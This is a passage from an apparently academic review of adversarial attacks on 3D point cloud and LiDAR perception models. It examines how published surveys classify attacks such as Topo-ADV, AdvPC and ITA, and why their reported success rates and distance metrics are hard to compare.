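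*Rethinking Metrics and Diffusion Architecture for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (2025) also provides some evidence on the distances themselves, though from generated clouds instead of attacked ones. Fifteen people each ranked clouds from three object categories by realism. In each of the 45 trials, they saw a real cloud and the closest match from each of four generative models. Their rankings correlated only moderately with a standard score based on distances between clouds (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). A version of Chamfer that also accounts for how densely the points are packed matched people's judgements better than plain Chamfer. The exact figures are uncertain with so few participants, but they give little support for treating Chamfer as a measure of what people see.

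Lou and colleagues argue instead that people readily spot a bump on a smooth surface but hardly notice changes to a complicated one. Their attack, HiT-ADV, therefore deforms objects where the curvature varies most. They also propose a measure, CSD, which takes the standard deviation of κ among each point's neighbours and computes the L2 distance between these values before and after the attack. They call their claim about perception an intuition, and their main experiments support it with distance measures and pictures rather than viewers' judgements.

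The Mechanical Turk results give a reason to doubt CSD. On ModelNet40 objects altered to fool PointNet, Lou and colleagues measured a CSD of 1.71 for GeoA3 and 0.95 for the attack of Xiang and colleagues. The lower score implies that the second attack's changes are less visible, but most viewers judged its objects to be further from the originals. The comparison isn't exact, because Lou and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with their own settings and the viewers had judged targeted ones, but the conflict with such a clear preference still needs an explanation.

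### Changing the topology

*Topo-ADV*, the attack that made PointNet classify an airplane as a piano, changes a shape's topology, which none of the measures above captures. Topology describes how a shape is connected, including its separate pieces, its loops (such as the handle of a cup) and its enclosed cavities. A finite set of points has no loops or cavities of its own, so the attack uses persistent homology to detect them at every scale.

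The method grows a ball around each point. Neighbouring balls merge, form loops and eventually enclose cavities, which fill in as the balls grow further. The method records the radii at which each feature appears and disappears, and the difference is the feature's lifetime. For points about 0.05 apart on a sphere of radius 1, the balls seal the surface at a radius of about 0.03 and fill the inside at 1, so the cavity has a lifetime of about 0.97. If an attacker slides some points along the surface and opens a gap of radius 0.2, the balls seal the surface only at 0.2, and the lifetime falls to 0.8.

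*Topo-ADV* turns these lifetimes into something that gradients can change:

1. Compute the features of the original and altered clouds. Pass the starting radius and lifetime of each feature through a small network, and add up the results, weighted by lifetime, to get one list of numbers per cloud.
2. Compute a topological loss from the difference between the two lists and from the lifetimes of the 50 longest-lived features of each type.
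3. Add a loss for misclassification and a geometric loss. The latter combines Chamfer distance with penalties for changes in the normals, changes in curvature and uneven movement of neighbouring points.
4. Take a gradient step, remove the part of each movement that leaves the surface, and limit each point's total movement to 0.55.
5. Repeat for up to 300 steps. The search first shortens the long lifetimes, to weaken existing features, and later lengthens them, to create new ones.

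The full objective, which the attack minimises, is

10 · misclassification + 0.001 · topology + 5 · geometry

One part of the topological loss appears to have the wrong sign. The text describes it as pushing the topology of the altered cloud away from that of the original, but it is the squared difference between the two lists of numbers, so minimising it keeps the topologies similar.

The attack fooled PointNet on 99.86% of ModelNet40 objects, but the topological loss seems to contribute little to that success. The rate was 99.19% with the misclassification loss alone and 99.09% with the topological loss added. The attack altered the topological features, mainly the cavities. The paper summarises the lifetimes of each type of feature as an entropy, which fell by about 1.49 on average for cavities and changed by no more than about 0.06 for pieces and loops. It counts the topology as changed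 if any of these entropies differs at all, which almost any movement of points would cause. Measuring point clouds from an ordinary gradient attack in the same way would show how much of the change comes from the topological loss.

The geometric limits are also looser than the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title suggests. A point may move by up to 0.55, more than half the radius of the unit ball. On ModelNet40, the average Chamfer distance was 0.0024 and the average Hausdorff distance was 0.23. Attack A has the same pattern of a small average and a distant outlier. If 0.23 is an unsquared distance, the furthest point is typically 0.23 from the nearest original point, for example because it has slid past the edge of a wing. If 0.23 is a squared distance, that point is about 0.48 away. The paper reports no test with human viewers.

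*Topo-ADV* supports its claim that the changes are hard to see with CSD and a score called Uniform, which measures how evenly the points of the altered cloud are spaced. The two measures give conflicting results on DGCNN, where *Topo-ADV* has the lowest (best) Uniform score of eleven attacks but the second-highest CSD. On PointNet, its Uniform score is 0.0121, while the other ten attacks score between 0.2883 and 0.3809.

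The gap probably comes more from how the scores were calculated than from the attacks. The figures for the other ten attacks match, to four decimal places, those Lou and colleagues published two years earlier. One of the ten, the attack by Xiang and colleagues, hardly moves most points, so its score of 0.2965 should be close to that of an unaltered cloud. To score 0.0121 under the same calculation, *Topo-ADV* would have to space the points far more evenly than they were before the attack.

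A comparison with another attack, CFG, has a similar problem. *Topo-ADV* lists CFG with an L2 distance of 0.22 and a Chamfer distance of 0.32, against 0.54 and 0.0024 for its own attack. When an attack only shifts points, no point's nearest neighbour in the other cloud can be further away than the point itself has moved. It follows that

Chamfer ≤ 2 · L2 / √n

if one uses the unsquared two-way Chamfer formula printed in the paper and takes L2 over the whole cloud of n points. For 1,024 points and an L2 distance of 0.22, the Chamfer distance can be at most 0.014. At least one of CFG's two figures must therefore come from a different formula, and the apparent 130-fold improvement in Chamfer distance may be partly or wholly a difference in definition.

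## Do the published tables classify the same attack in the same way?

Two surveys from 2023 classify 3D attacks in tables: Li and colleagues list 22 attacks, and Naderi and Bajić list 27. Twelve papers appear in both tables. The surveys give the same goal (targeted or untargeted) for seven of these. For four others, one survey gives both goals and the other gives only one. For the last, *AdvPC*, they give opposite goals. The other columns are harder to compare, partly because of mistakes and partly because the surveys divide attacks differently.

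### What each table counts

Li and colleagues sort their table by the algorithm that finds the change. Set against their interface column, the counts are:

| Method | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9 | 5 |
| GAN | 3 | 0 |
| Evolution | 0 | 2 |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1 | 0 |

Both evolutionary attacks are physical, which suggests that the two columns aren't independent. This alone is weak evidence, since two rows picked at random from this table would both be physical 12% of the time. A better argument is that evolution, unlike gradient descent, can run on the real software behind a LiDAR even though that software has abrupt steps. Comparing evolutionary with gradient attacks in this table would therefore partly mean comparing LiDAR systems with classifiers of clean CAD models.

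The classification of one of the two evolutionary rows is also doubtful. The row describes an attack on a system that combines a camera with a LiDAR. According to the survey's text, the attackers use an evolutionary method only to find the change to the camera image. They find the 3D part, a mesh, with the method of the rooftop attack, which the same table lists under "gradient".

Naderi and Bajić cover only point cloud classifiers, and their table has no interface column. They record how each attack changes the cloud: 12 shift points, 9 add them, 4 drop them and 2 "transform" the cloud. They also record whether the altered points lie on the object's surface (14 attacks) or off it (13). They label 25 of the 27 attacks white-box.

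The surveys also differ in what they count as a separate row. Li and colleagues give a paper two rows if it uses two algorithms, as with the rotation attacks CTRI and TSI, so their 22 rows come from 20 papers. Naderi and Bajić give a paper several rows if it changes the cloud in several ways or by different amounts, so deleting 100 points and deleting 200 points are separate rows. Their 27 rows come from only 16 papers. The paper by Xiang and colleagues has one row in Li and colleagues' table and four in Naderi and Bajić's.

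The number of attacks in each category depends on whether we count table rows or papers. In Naderi and Bajić's table, 15 rows are untargeted, 11 are targeted and one is both, so untargeted attacks seem more common. Counting each paper once gives eight targeted, seven untargeted and one that is both.

### Targeted or untargeted?

The surveys give different goals for five papers:

| Attack | Li and colleagues | Naderi and Bajić | Evidence |
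|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | Untargeted | Targeted | Mostly untargeted tests, with targeted ones in the appendix |
| Attack of Tsai and colleagues | Both | Targeted | Tests of both kinds |
| JGBA | Both | Targeted | An untargeted objective and tests with chosen targets |
| Salience occlusion | Untargeted | Both | A method that allows both |
| ITA | Both | Targeted | A stated focus on targeted attacks |

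In the first four cases, the paper supports both targeted and untargeted attacks, but at least one survey records only one of the two. *AdvPC* uses mainly untargeted attacks, and its appendix adds tests that try every possible target for each object. The label "targeted" therefore fits only the appendix. Li and colleagues' classification is closer, but their text wrongly states that *AdvPC* evaluates only untargeted attacks.

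Differing definitions may also contribute. AdvPC carries out an untargeted attack by aiming at whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. Naderi and Bajić count aiming at the most likely wrong class as one of two common kinds of targeted attack, so AdvPC's main tests come close to being targeted by their definition. Li and colleagues don't apply a consistent rule either. They mark CTRI as targeted, although it too aims at the class the model scores second-highest. The ambiguity disappears if the label depends on what counts as success, so that an attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts, whichever class the search aims at.

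Naderi and Bajić's text also contradicts their table. The table lists AdvPC, LG-GAN, GeoA3 and a fourth attack as targeted, but in the text they cite the same four papers as examples of non-targeted attacks. The table is right about GeoA3, since Wen and colleagues say in their abstract that they use a targeted loss, and about LG-GAN, which takes the target class as an input.

The tables disagree about ITA, the "imperceptible transfer attack", for a different reason. In *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Liu and Hu (2021) write that they focus on targeted attacks because these are more challenging. However, they define success as fooling the model, without specifying that its answer must match the target. This may be why Li and colleagues marked ITA as both targeted and untargeted.

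### One idea in four attacks

ITA is also the clearest error in a method column. Li and colleagues list it under "GAN" in their table but discuss it among gradient methods in their text. The attack moves each point only along the surface normal, by less than 0.02 for objects scaled to a unit ball. To make the result transfer, Liu and Hu train a small network T that distorts the altered cloud before it reaches the classifier. The training alternates between two steps:

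1. Search for an altered cloud that fools the classifier both directly and after T has distorted it.
2. Update T so that the classifier recognises the distorted cloud again.

After ten rounds, T stays fixed and the attacker searches for movements that fool the classifier when the cloud passes through T first. The two steps work against each other, as in the training of a GAN, which probably explains the label. But the altered cloud is the original plus movements found by gradient descent, not the output of a generator.

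The row also seems to mix two versions of ITA. It lists the learned transformation as the key idea, but its success rate of 29.89% matches a transfer test that Liu and Hu ran without that transformation. The same test with the transformation gave 76.74%.

The interface column has its own error. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, present an attack called AOF, which separates the broad shape of a cloud from its fine detail. They link each point to its nearest neighbours and describe the links with a matrix, the graph Laplacian. Its eigenvectors are patterns over the points, sorted from smooth to jagged. If the columns of V are the m smoothest patterns, the low-frequency part of a cloud X is

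X_low = V Vᵀ X

The attack has to fool the classifier F with both the whole altered cloud and its low-frequency part, so it minimises

(1 − γ) · f(F(X′)) + γ · f(F(X′_low))

where f is Carlini and Wagner's function and γ is 0.25. Li and colleagues mark AOF as physical in their table but describe it in their section on digital attacks. The text is right, because the attack edits the coordinates of ModelNet40 objects, and the experimental set-up involves no printed object or sensor. Correcting the entry changes the totals from 14 digital and 8 physical attacks to 15 and 7.

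AOF's formula has the same form as AdvPC's, with a smoothing filter in place of the autoencoder. ITA and JGBA use a similar idea. In all four attacks, the altered cloud has to fool the classifier after an extra step has changed it again, but the surveys spread them over several categories:

| Attack | Extra step | Li and colleagues | Naderi and Bajić |
|---|---|---|---|
| JGBA | Outlier removal | Gradient | Shift |
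| AdvPC | Autoencoder | GAN | Transform |
| AOF | Low-frequency filter | Gradient | Transform (text only) |
| ITA | Learned distortion | GAN | Shift |

All four attacks use gradients to move existing points, so "gradient" and "shift" would fit every row. "Transform" is a vague category. Naderi and Bajić use it in their text for attacks designed in another domain, such as the frequency domain, but the only two attacks they label "transform" in their table are AdvPC and LG-GAN, which they discuss in their section on generative models.

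The knowledge column in Naderi and Bajić's table also classifies similar attacks differently. It marks ITA as black-box and AdvPC as white-box, although both attackers compute the change on a model they know fully and then try it on other models. Naderi and Bajić reason that moving points along their normals requires no knowledge of the network's architecture. Finding the direction doesn't require it, but ITA still needs gradients to decide how far each point moves. A clearer entry would specify which model the attacker knows, for example "full access to the surrogate, none to the victim". The shape-invariant attack of Huang and colleagues would need two entries, for its white-box and black-box versions.

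### One name for two works

"ShapeAdv" means different things in the two tables. Naderi and Bajić use it for an attack by Lee and colleagues, which changes the compressed form of a cloud inside an autoencoder. Li and colleagues use it for the work of Liu, Yu and Su (2019), who call their methods "shape attacks" in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*. A reader who merged the tables by name would combine an untargeted attack with one that Naderi and Bajić mark as targeted, even though the surveys don't disagree about either work. "ISO" could cause similar confusion. In Li and colleagues' table it stands for the salience occlusion attack, which is unrelated to the printed objects of ε-ISO.

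The paper on shape attacks also shows what happens when several attacks share a row. It contains four:

- The distributional attack moves points but keeps them close to the object's original surface.
- Perturbation resampling deforms the surface and spreads points evenly over it after each gradient step.
- "Sticks" are thin lines of points that stand out from the object.
- "Sinks" pull surrounding points towards a few chosen positions.

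Li and colleagues describe only resampling, sticks and sinks, and give them one row with a single distance, L2, although the search for sticks also uses the Chamfer distance. Naderi and Bajić describe Liu and colleagues' paper better by giving it four rows, but three of the rows have a doubtful entry. They classify resampling, sticks and sinks as adding points, whereas Liu and colleagues write that they consider only shifting points, and they build a stick by moving existing points onto it. The mistake is understandable for sticks, because the paper's formula joins the sticks to the cloud as if they were extra points. For sinks, it contradicts Naderi and Bajić's own description of points being pulled.

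### Other ways to sort attacks

Li and colleagues sort attacks by algorithm because the split into adding, dropping and shifting points leaves out attacks that don't act on point clouds. They give two examples, an attack on meshes and an attack on networks for voxel grids. The mesh attack is a convincing example. The second, the salience occlusion attack, is less convincing because it also works on point clouds, and Naderi and Bajić list it under "drop".

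Sorting attacks by algorithm doesn't show how they change the object. The "gradient" category holds 14 of the 22 attacks, including one that deletes points, one that puts a mesh on a car's roof and one that rotates the whole object. The type of change determines which distance measures make sense and which defences could work. An outlier filter can remove points that an attacker has added far from the surface, but it cannot restore deleted ones. Li and colleagues partly provide this information in their text, where attacks that rotate objects form a separate category, but their table splits the same attacks between "gradient" and "random".

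It is also useful to know whether an attack keeps points on the surface, since stray points are easy to see and filter out. Naderi and Bajić define an on-surface attack as one that leaves the points along the object's original surface, but they give this label to ITA, which moves every point straight off the surface. The shape-invariant attack instead restricts each point to the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the surface there. If "on-surface" is meant to include points very close to the surface, the label needs a distance threshold. Without one, ITA counts as on-surface, while the point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues counts as off-surface even though they aim to shift points only negligibly.

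A newer scheme defines access in a way that a computer can check. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, present a program for testing LiDAR models. The model runs as a separate service and answers three kinds of request. One returns a description of the model, one its predictions and one the gradient for a given input. An attack is white-box if it requests gradients and black-box if it requests only predictions. The attacks in the program are:

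| Task | Attack | Access | Data the attack changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Projected gradient descent | White-box | Range image |
| Segmentation | Square Attack, a random search | Black-box | Range image |
| Detection | Shifting, removing or adding points | White-box | Point cloud |
| Detection | LiDAttack | Black-box | Point cloud |

A log of requests could settle many disagreements about the knowledge column. If the surrogate and victim ran as separate services, the log for AdvPC or ITA would contain gradient requests to the surrogate and none to the victim. The last column separates attacks that edit the point cloud from those that edit the range image made from it, while other tables list both as "digital".

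The scheme has no field for the attacker's goal or the distance metric, and it doesn't separate victim models that return scores from those that return only labels. Its fields for task and data type also vary together, since every segmentation attack changes the range image and every detection attack changes the point cloud. If segmentation proved easier to attack, readers could not tell from the results whether the task or the type of data was responsible.

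### Classifying Topo-ADV

*Topo-ADV* describes attacks on a shape's topology as "a new threat model for 3D deep learning". Classifying the attack field by field gives a way to test this claim:

| Field | Entry | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any class except the correct one | Saliency attack of Zheng and colleagues |
| Knowledge | White-box | Attacks of Xiang and colleagues |
| Interface | Digital, coordinates in the data file | Attacks of Xiang and colleagues |
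| Type of change | Shifts points within the tangent plane | Shape-invariant attack |
| Method | Projected gradient descent with a topological loss | None for the topological loss |
| Budget | At most 0.55 per point | HiT-ADV, with the same limit |
| Distance penalties | Chamfer, normals, curvature and uneven movement | GeoA3 for Chamfer and curvature |

The attack counts as untargeted even though it made the classifier label an airplane as a piano, because the attacker did not choose that label in advance. It is digital even on ScanObjectNN, whose objects come from real scans, because the attacker edits the point clouds after scanning. It would presumably count as on-surface under Naderi and Bajić's scheme, but moving a point along a tangent plane takes it off a curved surface. On a sphere of radius 1, a point that moves 0.55 along its tangent plane ends up 0.14 above the surface.

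A threat model usually means a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and *Topo-ADV* changes none of these. As in many earlier attacks, the attacker wants the network to predict a wrong class, knows its parameters and can edit the file.

Some researchers also count the changes an attacker may make as part of the threat model. Under that definition, an attacker who can only rotate an object has a different threat model from one who can move each point separately. *Topo-ADV* allows any movement within the tangent plane up to 0.55, whatever the effect on loops and cavities. Topology enters only through the loss, so it doesn't define the permitted changes. An ordinary gradient attack with the same two limits could in principle produce every point cloud that Topo-ADV can, and the version of Topo-ADV without the topological loss succeeded almost as often as the full version.

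Topology could be part of a new threat model if it changed what the attacker wants or is allowed to do. For example, the attacker might want a program that counts the holes in a machine part to give the wrong number, or might be allowed to make only changes that preserve the number of holes. *Topo-ADV* also makes a narrower claim, that no earlier attack on point clouds directly optimises persistent homology. This claim is about the method, which is the only field in which the table has no earlier example.

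## Can the success-rate column show which attack is stronger?

Li and colleagues print one success rate for each of the 22 attacks in their table, from 29.89% for ITA to 100% for three others. The column looks like a ranking, but five of the rates, traced to the original experiments, turn out to measure different things:

| Attack | Rate | Victim | Goal and knowledge | Limit on the change | What the rate counts |
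|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DAdv | 99% | PointNet | Targeted, white-box | None, the search minimises distance | Pairs of object and target class |
| Saliency | 40% | Probably PointNet++ | Untargeted, white-box | 200 of 1,024 points deleted | Probably all errors after deletion |
| AdvPC | 64.4% | PointNet++, from DGCNN | Untargeted, transfer | 0.18 per coordinate | All errors, including those without an attack |
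| ITA | 29.89% | PointNet++, from DGCNN | Target class in the search, transfer | 0.02 along the normal | Errors on objects classified correctly before |
| Rooftop mesh | 80% | One of two versions of PIXOR | Hiding a car, probably white-box | Size and position of the mesh | Cars hidden in simulated scans |

### Where the figures come from

The 99% for 3DAdv seems to come from the abstract by Xiang and colleagues, which reports a rate above 99% for all targeted attacks, although several fell short. The survey's text gives 100% for the same attack. The original search has no fixed limit on the size of the change, but Liu and Hu later ran the attack on PointNet with a cap on how far each point may move. It succeeded 13% of the time with a cap of 0.01, 24% with 0.02 and 73% with 0.05. Such a cap especially restricts this attack, which tends to move a few points a long way, but the test shows how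 much a rate near 100% can depend on having no fixed limit.

The 40% for the saliency attack is harder to trace, because Zheng and colleagues report accuracy after the attack instead of a success rate, and none of the accuracies in their text corresponds exactly to 40%. The closest are for PointNet++ with 200 points deleted, which had an accuracy of 59.5% on 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to point clouds, and 58.5% on ModelNet40. The error rates were therefore 40.5% and 41.5%. The same attack reduced PointNet's accuracy to 44.3%, an error rate of 55.7%. When the attack deleted 600 points, PointNet's accuracy fell almost to zero, while deleting 600 random points left it above 80%. A table could therefore list 40%, 56% or nearly 100% for this attack without misreporting any experiment.

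Tu and colleagues report an 80% success rate for the rooftop mesh in their abstract. In their detailed results, the rate is 77.3% against the detector PIXOR and 80.9% against a version of it that records the density of points in each grid cell. The ordinary version records only whether a cell is filled, which blocks gradients. For such detectors they describe a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, so the 77.3% may come from that method, although the survey lists the attack under "gradient". They also trained a second PIXOR from a different random seed, and a mesh designed for that copy hid 72.1% of cars. Retraining the same detector therefore changed the rate by about five percentage points.

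### ITA's many success rates

ITA has the lowest rate in the table, yet it succeeded on 93% to 100% of objects when Liu and Hu attacked a PointNet whose parameters they knew. To find the surface normal along which it moves a point, the attack takes the point's 20 nearest neighbours and computes the direction in which they spread out least. The new position is

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + Δᵢuᵢ with |Δᵢ| < B

where uᵢ is the normal, Δᵢ the length of the movement and B the limit. The search therefore adjusts one number per point instead of three. The small network that distorts the cloud during the search, to improve transfer, has two linear layers. After training, it mostly shifts, rotates and shears the cloud.

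The success rate depends on the limit, the victim and the kind of distortion:

| Surrogate and victim | Limit B | Distortion during the search | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, known | 0.01 | Not stated | 93% |
| PointNet, known | 0.02 to 0.05 | Not stated | 100% |
| PointNet to Point Transformer | 0.02 | None | 4.15% |
| DGCNN to PointNet++ | 0.02 | None | 29.89% |
| DGCNN to PointNet++ | 0.02 | Random, whole cloud | 46.20% |
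| DGCNN to PointNet++ | 0.02 | Random, point by point | 51.92% |
| DGCNN to PointNet++ | 0.02 | Learned | 76.74% |

The survey's success rate of 29.89% is the highest of 20 transfer results for the attack without its learned distortion. Those results average 16.9%. With the distortion, the same 20 pairs of networks average 58.7%. The survey's rate is therefore too high to represent a typical transfer without the distortion and too low to represent the complete attack.

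The learned distortion also helps other attacks. When Liu and Hu added it to Xiang and colleagues' attack, the transfer rate from DGCNN to PointNet++ rose from 13.53% to 62.51%, twice the rate the survey lists for ITA. The distortion accounts for more of ITA's success than moving points along their normals does, at least for this pair of networks.

It isn't clear what the 29.89% is a percentage of. Liu and Hu used 250 objects, so each object should count for 0.4%, and no whole number of objects gives 29.89%. Giving each object nine targets makes 2,250 pairs, but no whole number of pairs gives 29.89% either. The figure may be an average over several runs.

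Comparing attacks by the size of the change at a 100% success rate would avoid some of these problems, and Liu and Hu also do this. For 3DAdv on PointNet, they list an L2 distance of 0.3032, a Hausdorff distance of 0.0105 and a Chamfer distance of 0.0003. Xiang and colleagues published these figures as averages for three separate attacks, which respectively shifted points, added points with a Hausdorff penalty and added points with a Chamfer penalty. The row therefore appears to present results from three attacks as if they came from one.

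### Errors that occur without an attack

Researchers differ in how they treat the mistakes a classifier makes on unaltered objects. In *AdvPC*, the success rate is the share of all attacked objects that the network misclassifies, or one minus its accuracy. PointNet's accuracy on clean objects is 92.8%, so an "attack" that changes nothing has a success rate of 7.2%. For the other networks, this rate is 8.5% (both versions of PointNet++) and 6.3% (DGCNN).

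Liu and Hu instead attack only objects that the classifier gets right, so their zero-budget rate is zero for a network without a defence. It rises to between 0.58% and 0.93% with the four defences they test, because a defence that deletes or rebuilds points can itself cause a mistake. The undefended network's zero-budget rate is therefore not quite the right baseline for a defended network.

If every object that the network misclassified before the attack stays misclassified, one can convert a rate s that counts all errors into a rate for the other objects:

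(s − e) / (1 − e)

where e is the error rate on clean objects. The conversion matters most for low rates. In the transfer from DGCNN to PointNet, with e = 7.2%, it gives:

| Attack | Rate in *AdvPC* | Converted rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | 19.6% | 13.4% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 9.2% | 2.2% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 7.2% | 0% |

AdvPC looks about twice as effective as the attack of Xiang and colleagues before conversion, and six times as effective after it. The survey's 64.4% figure changes less, falling to 61.1%.

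The difference in counting may also explain why papers disagree about the same attack. Xiang and colleagues found that clouds with shifted points transferred from PointNet to DGCNN 1.9% of the time, and Tang and colleagues later found 1.4%. *AdvPC* reports 6.8%, but that is only 0.5 percentage points above DGCNN's error rate on clean clouds.

These corrections are approximate because the clean error rates probably come from a different set of objects. The attacks in *AdvPC* use 250 objects, and accuracies of 91.5% and 93.7% are impossible with that number, so they may come from the full test set. PointNet may make slightly fewer errors on the 250 objects than on the rest. This would help explain why Tsai and colleagues' attack has a success rate of only 6.4% in some transfers to PointNet, below the supposed minimum of 7.2%, as if the attack had made the network more accurate. Running the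 classifier on the 250 objects without any attack would give the correct baseline.

Converting accuracy after an attack into a success rate creates the same problem. When Zheng and colleagues deleted up to 200 points at random, PointNet++ still classified 88% to 90% of ModelNet40 objects correctly. At least 10 percentage points of the 41.5% error rate after the attack would therefore have occurred without it. They also used only one prediction per object. Combining predictions for several rotated copies would have raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

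The success rate of an attack on detection also needs a baseline. When Cao and colleagues drove past their printed LiDAR-Adv object, Apollo missed it in all 36 frames, and it also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18. The attack clearly made the object harder to detect, but a third of the misses might have occurred with any object of that kind. The frames are also less informative than 36 separate tests, because they come from a car passing the same object.

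Tu and colleagues leave out cars that return fewer than ten points. A similar rule in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* removes 2,898 of 28,742 labelled cars, about 10%. Leaving these cars out makes the success rate a better measure of the attack, since detectors often miss such sparse objects anyway, but the rate then doesn't apply to all cars on the road.

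That paper also defines success differently, as the relative fall in the detector's mean average precision:

(p₀ − pₐ) / p₀

where p₀ is the precision before the attack and pₐ the precision after it. If average precision falls from 80% to 40%, the success rate is 50%, even if the attack hides fewer than half the cars. Average precision also falls when a detector returns false boxes or places real ones badly. The result depends on whether one compares boxes in 3D or from above, as well. For the detector PointPillar, p₀ is 77.57% in 3D and 86.76% from above, so the same fall of 20 percentage points gives a success rate of 26% or 23%. The 80% for the rooftop mesh is a share of cars, and neither formula converts it into this measure.

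### The best result of the hardest attack

Most papers contain dozens of success rates, so a survey needs a rule for choosing one. Li and colleagues write under their tables of black-box and physical attacks on image models that they count only "the best result of the hardest attack" in each paper. The table of 3D attacks has no such note, and the rule fits some of its rows better than others.

The rule fits AdvPC if "hardest attack" means transfer. At a budget of 0.18, AdvPC's 12 transfer results range from 12.0% to 64.4%, and the survey reports the highest. In white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the network's parameters, AdvPC succeeded 94.8% to 99.2% of the time. The rule also fits ITA if one ignores the learned distortion. It does not fit 3DAdv, whose hardest white-box setting, adding a single miniature airplane, succeeded 54.6% of the time. Transfer was harder still, and the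 best rate against a network with a different architecture was 16.9%, with three added clusters.

Using the same rule for all three attacks changes their order:

| Attack | Survey's table | Best rate on a known network | Best transfer to a different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DAdv | 99% | 100% | 16.9% |
| AdvPC | 64.4% | 99.2% | 64.4% |
| ITA | 29.89% | 100% | 76.74% |

The survey's column puts 3DAdv first and ITA last, while the transfer column reverses the order. On known networks, all three attacks have almost the same success rate. The transfer column isn't a fair ranking either, because the attacks had different limits and Xiang and colleagues tested transfer only from PointNet, which was a poorer surrogate than DGCNN in later tests. But the reversal does show that the survey's order depends on which experiment each row uses.

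The rule makes sense because, when a paper reports both an easy test and a hard one, the hard one is usually more informative about the attack. But it penalises thorough testing, since the hardest test depends on what the researchers chose to try. An attack tested only on a known PointNet keeps its high rate, while one also tested for transfer to other networks gets a lower one. Choosing the best result instead rewards extra testing, because researchers who try more pairs of networks have more chances of a high score.

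The "efficiency" column has a similar weakness. It labels 12 of the 3D attacks "efficient" and 10 "costly". Li and colleagues define efficiency as the number of queries for query-based attacks on images, but they don't define it for 3D attacks, most of which use gradients instead. ITA is labeled "efficient" even though its printed algorithm uses far more steps than AdvPC, which is labeled "costly". ITA uses 5,000 steps to alter a cloud and 500 to train the distortion, then 500 for the final attack, whereas AdvPC runs 200 steps from each of two starting points. AdvPC also needs an autoencoder, but the attacker can train it once and use it for every object.

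The rooftop mesh is also labelled "costly", but one search produces a mesh that the attacker can put on any small car. LG-GAN is "efficient" only if one excludes its eight hours of training. Listing the steps or seconds per object, with any training time given separately, would be more useful than either label.

### Valid and invalid inferences

A correctly labelled row shows that someone has built an attack of that kind and that it worked in at least one setting, even if its success rate can't be compared with any other row's. For example, the rooftop row is good evidence that a single mesh can hide most cars from a particular detector in simulated scans. But the survey's entry for AOF wrongly calls the attack physical, so it is no evidence that the attack works on a real object.

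Some combinations of labels don't appear in the survey's table, such as a physical attack labelled "GAN". This may point to a gap in research, but it may also reflect the choice of papers, since Li and colleagues say that they selected highly cited or representative work. The table has no row for a boundary-search attack, for example, although they twice mention one in their text, 3DHacker, which searches along the decision boundary.

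The success-rate column can't be used to rank attacks across rows. Twelve of the 22 rates lie between 94.69% and 100%, a range of about five percentage points, and retraining PIXOR changed the rooftop attack's success rate by about as much. Other networks may vary less, but without repeated runs, readers can't tell whether a gap of two or three percentage points comes from the attack or from the particular copy of the victim network. Larger gaps can come from the budget, the counting rule or the choice of experiment, as they do for 3DAdv and ITA.

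Trends by year are no more reliable. The average rates for the years in the table are:

| Year | Attacks | Average rate | Average with ITA at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| 2020 | 10 | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 2021 | 2 | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 2022 | 3 | 76.6% | 99.9% |

Attacks seem to improve until 2021 and then get much worse. If ITA's row used its white-box rate of 100%, attacks would seem to improve every year. The trend depends on which rate is used in that one row, so it can't show whether attacks have progressed.

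The same problem affects the conclusion that gradient methods beat evolutionary ones. The 14 gradient attacks average 87.7% and the two evolutionary attacks 80.5%. But both evolutionary attacks are physical, and the four gradient attacks that really are physical average about the same, at 80.2%. Two evolutionary attacks are also too few to support a conclusion, and one of them uses evolution only for its camera image.

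The fairest comparison in the table is between the two versions of LiDAR-Adv. The gradient version succeeded in 71% of cases and the evolutionary version in 62%, a difference of only four cases out of 45. The review *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the evolutionary version's success rates as low, which seems too harsh for such a small gap. Even a clear difference would only show which version of LiDAR-Adv works better against Apollo.

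## What happens when attacks are compared under one protocol?

Success rates that can't be compared across papers become easier to compare when the attacks are rerun under one protocol, with the same objects, victim models and rules. Several research groups have done this, but the ranking of the attacks still changes with the distance metric, the victim model and the defence.

### Ten attacks on undefended classifiers

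To test WAAttack and SubAttack, the gradient attacks with adaptive steps, Chen and colleagues ran them alongside eight older attacks. All ten were untargeted and white-box. The results for PointNet on ModelNet40 were:

| Attack | Success | Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) | L2 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DAdv | 100% | 4.60 | 3.75 | 0.77 | 93.6 |
| JGBA | 99.9% | 27.68 | 6.74 | 1.53 | 5.1 |
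| GeoA3 | 100% | 6.55 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 97.2 |
| GSDA | 100% | 5.04 | 1.31 | 1.32 | 99.7 |
| SI-Adv | 100% | 3.72 | 2.57 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| PF-Attack | 95.5% | 21.24 | 2.44 | 1.75 | 10.6 |
| CIM | 99.9% | 3.81 | 2.51 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| HiT-ADV | 100% | 44.67 | 3.97 | 1.42 | 35.4 |
| WAAttack | 100% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| SubAttack | 100% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

SI-Adv is the shape-invariant attack of Huang and colleagues. GSDA alters a point cloud's frequencies, and CIM tries to preserve its curvature. Nine of the ten attacks succeeded on at least 99.9% of objects, so their success rates are too close to rank them. The exception, PF-Attack, is designed to transfer between models, which this test doesn't measure.

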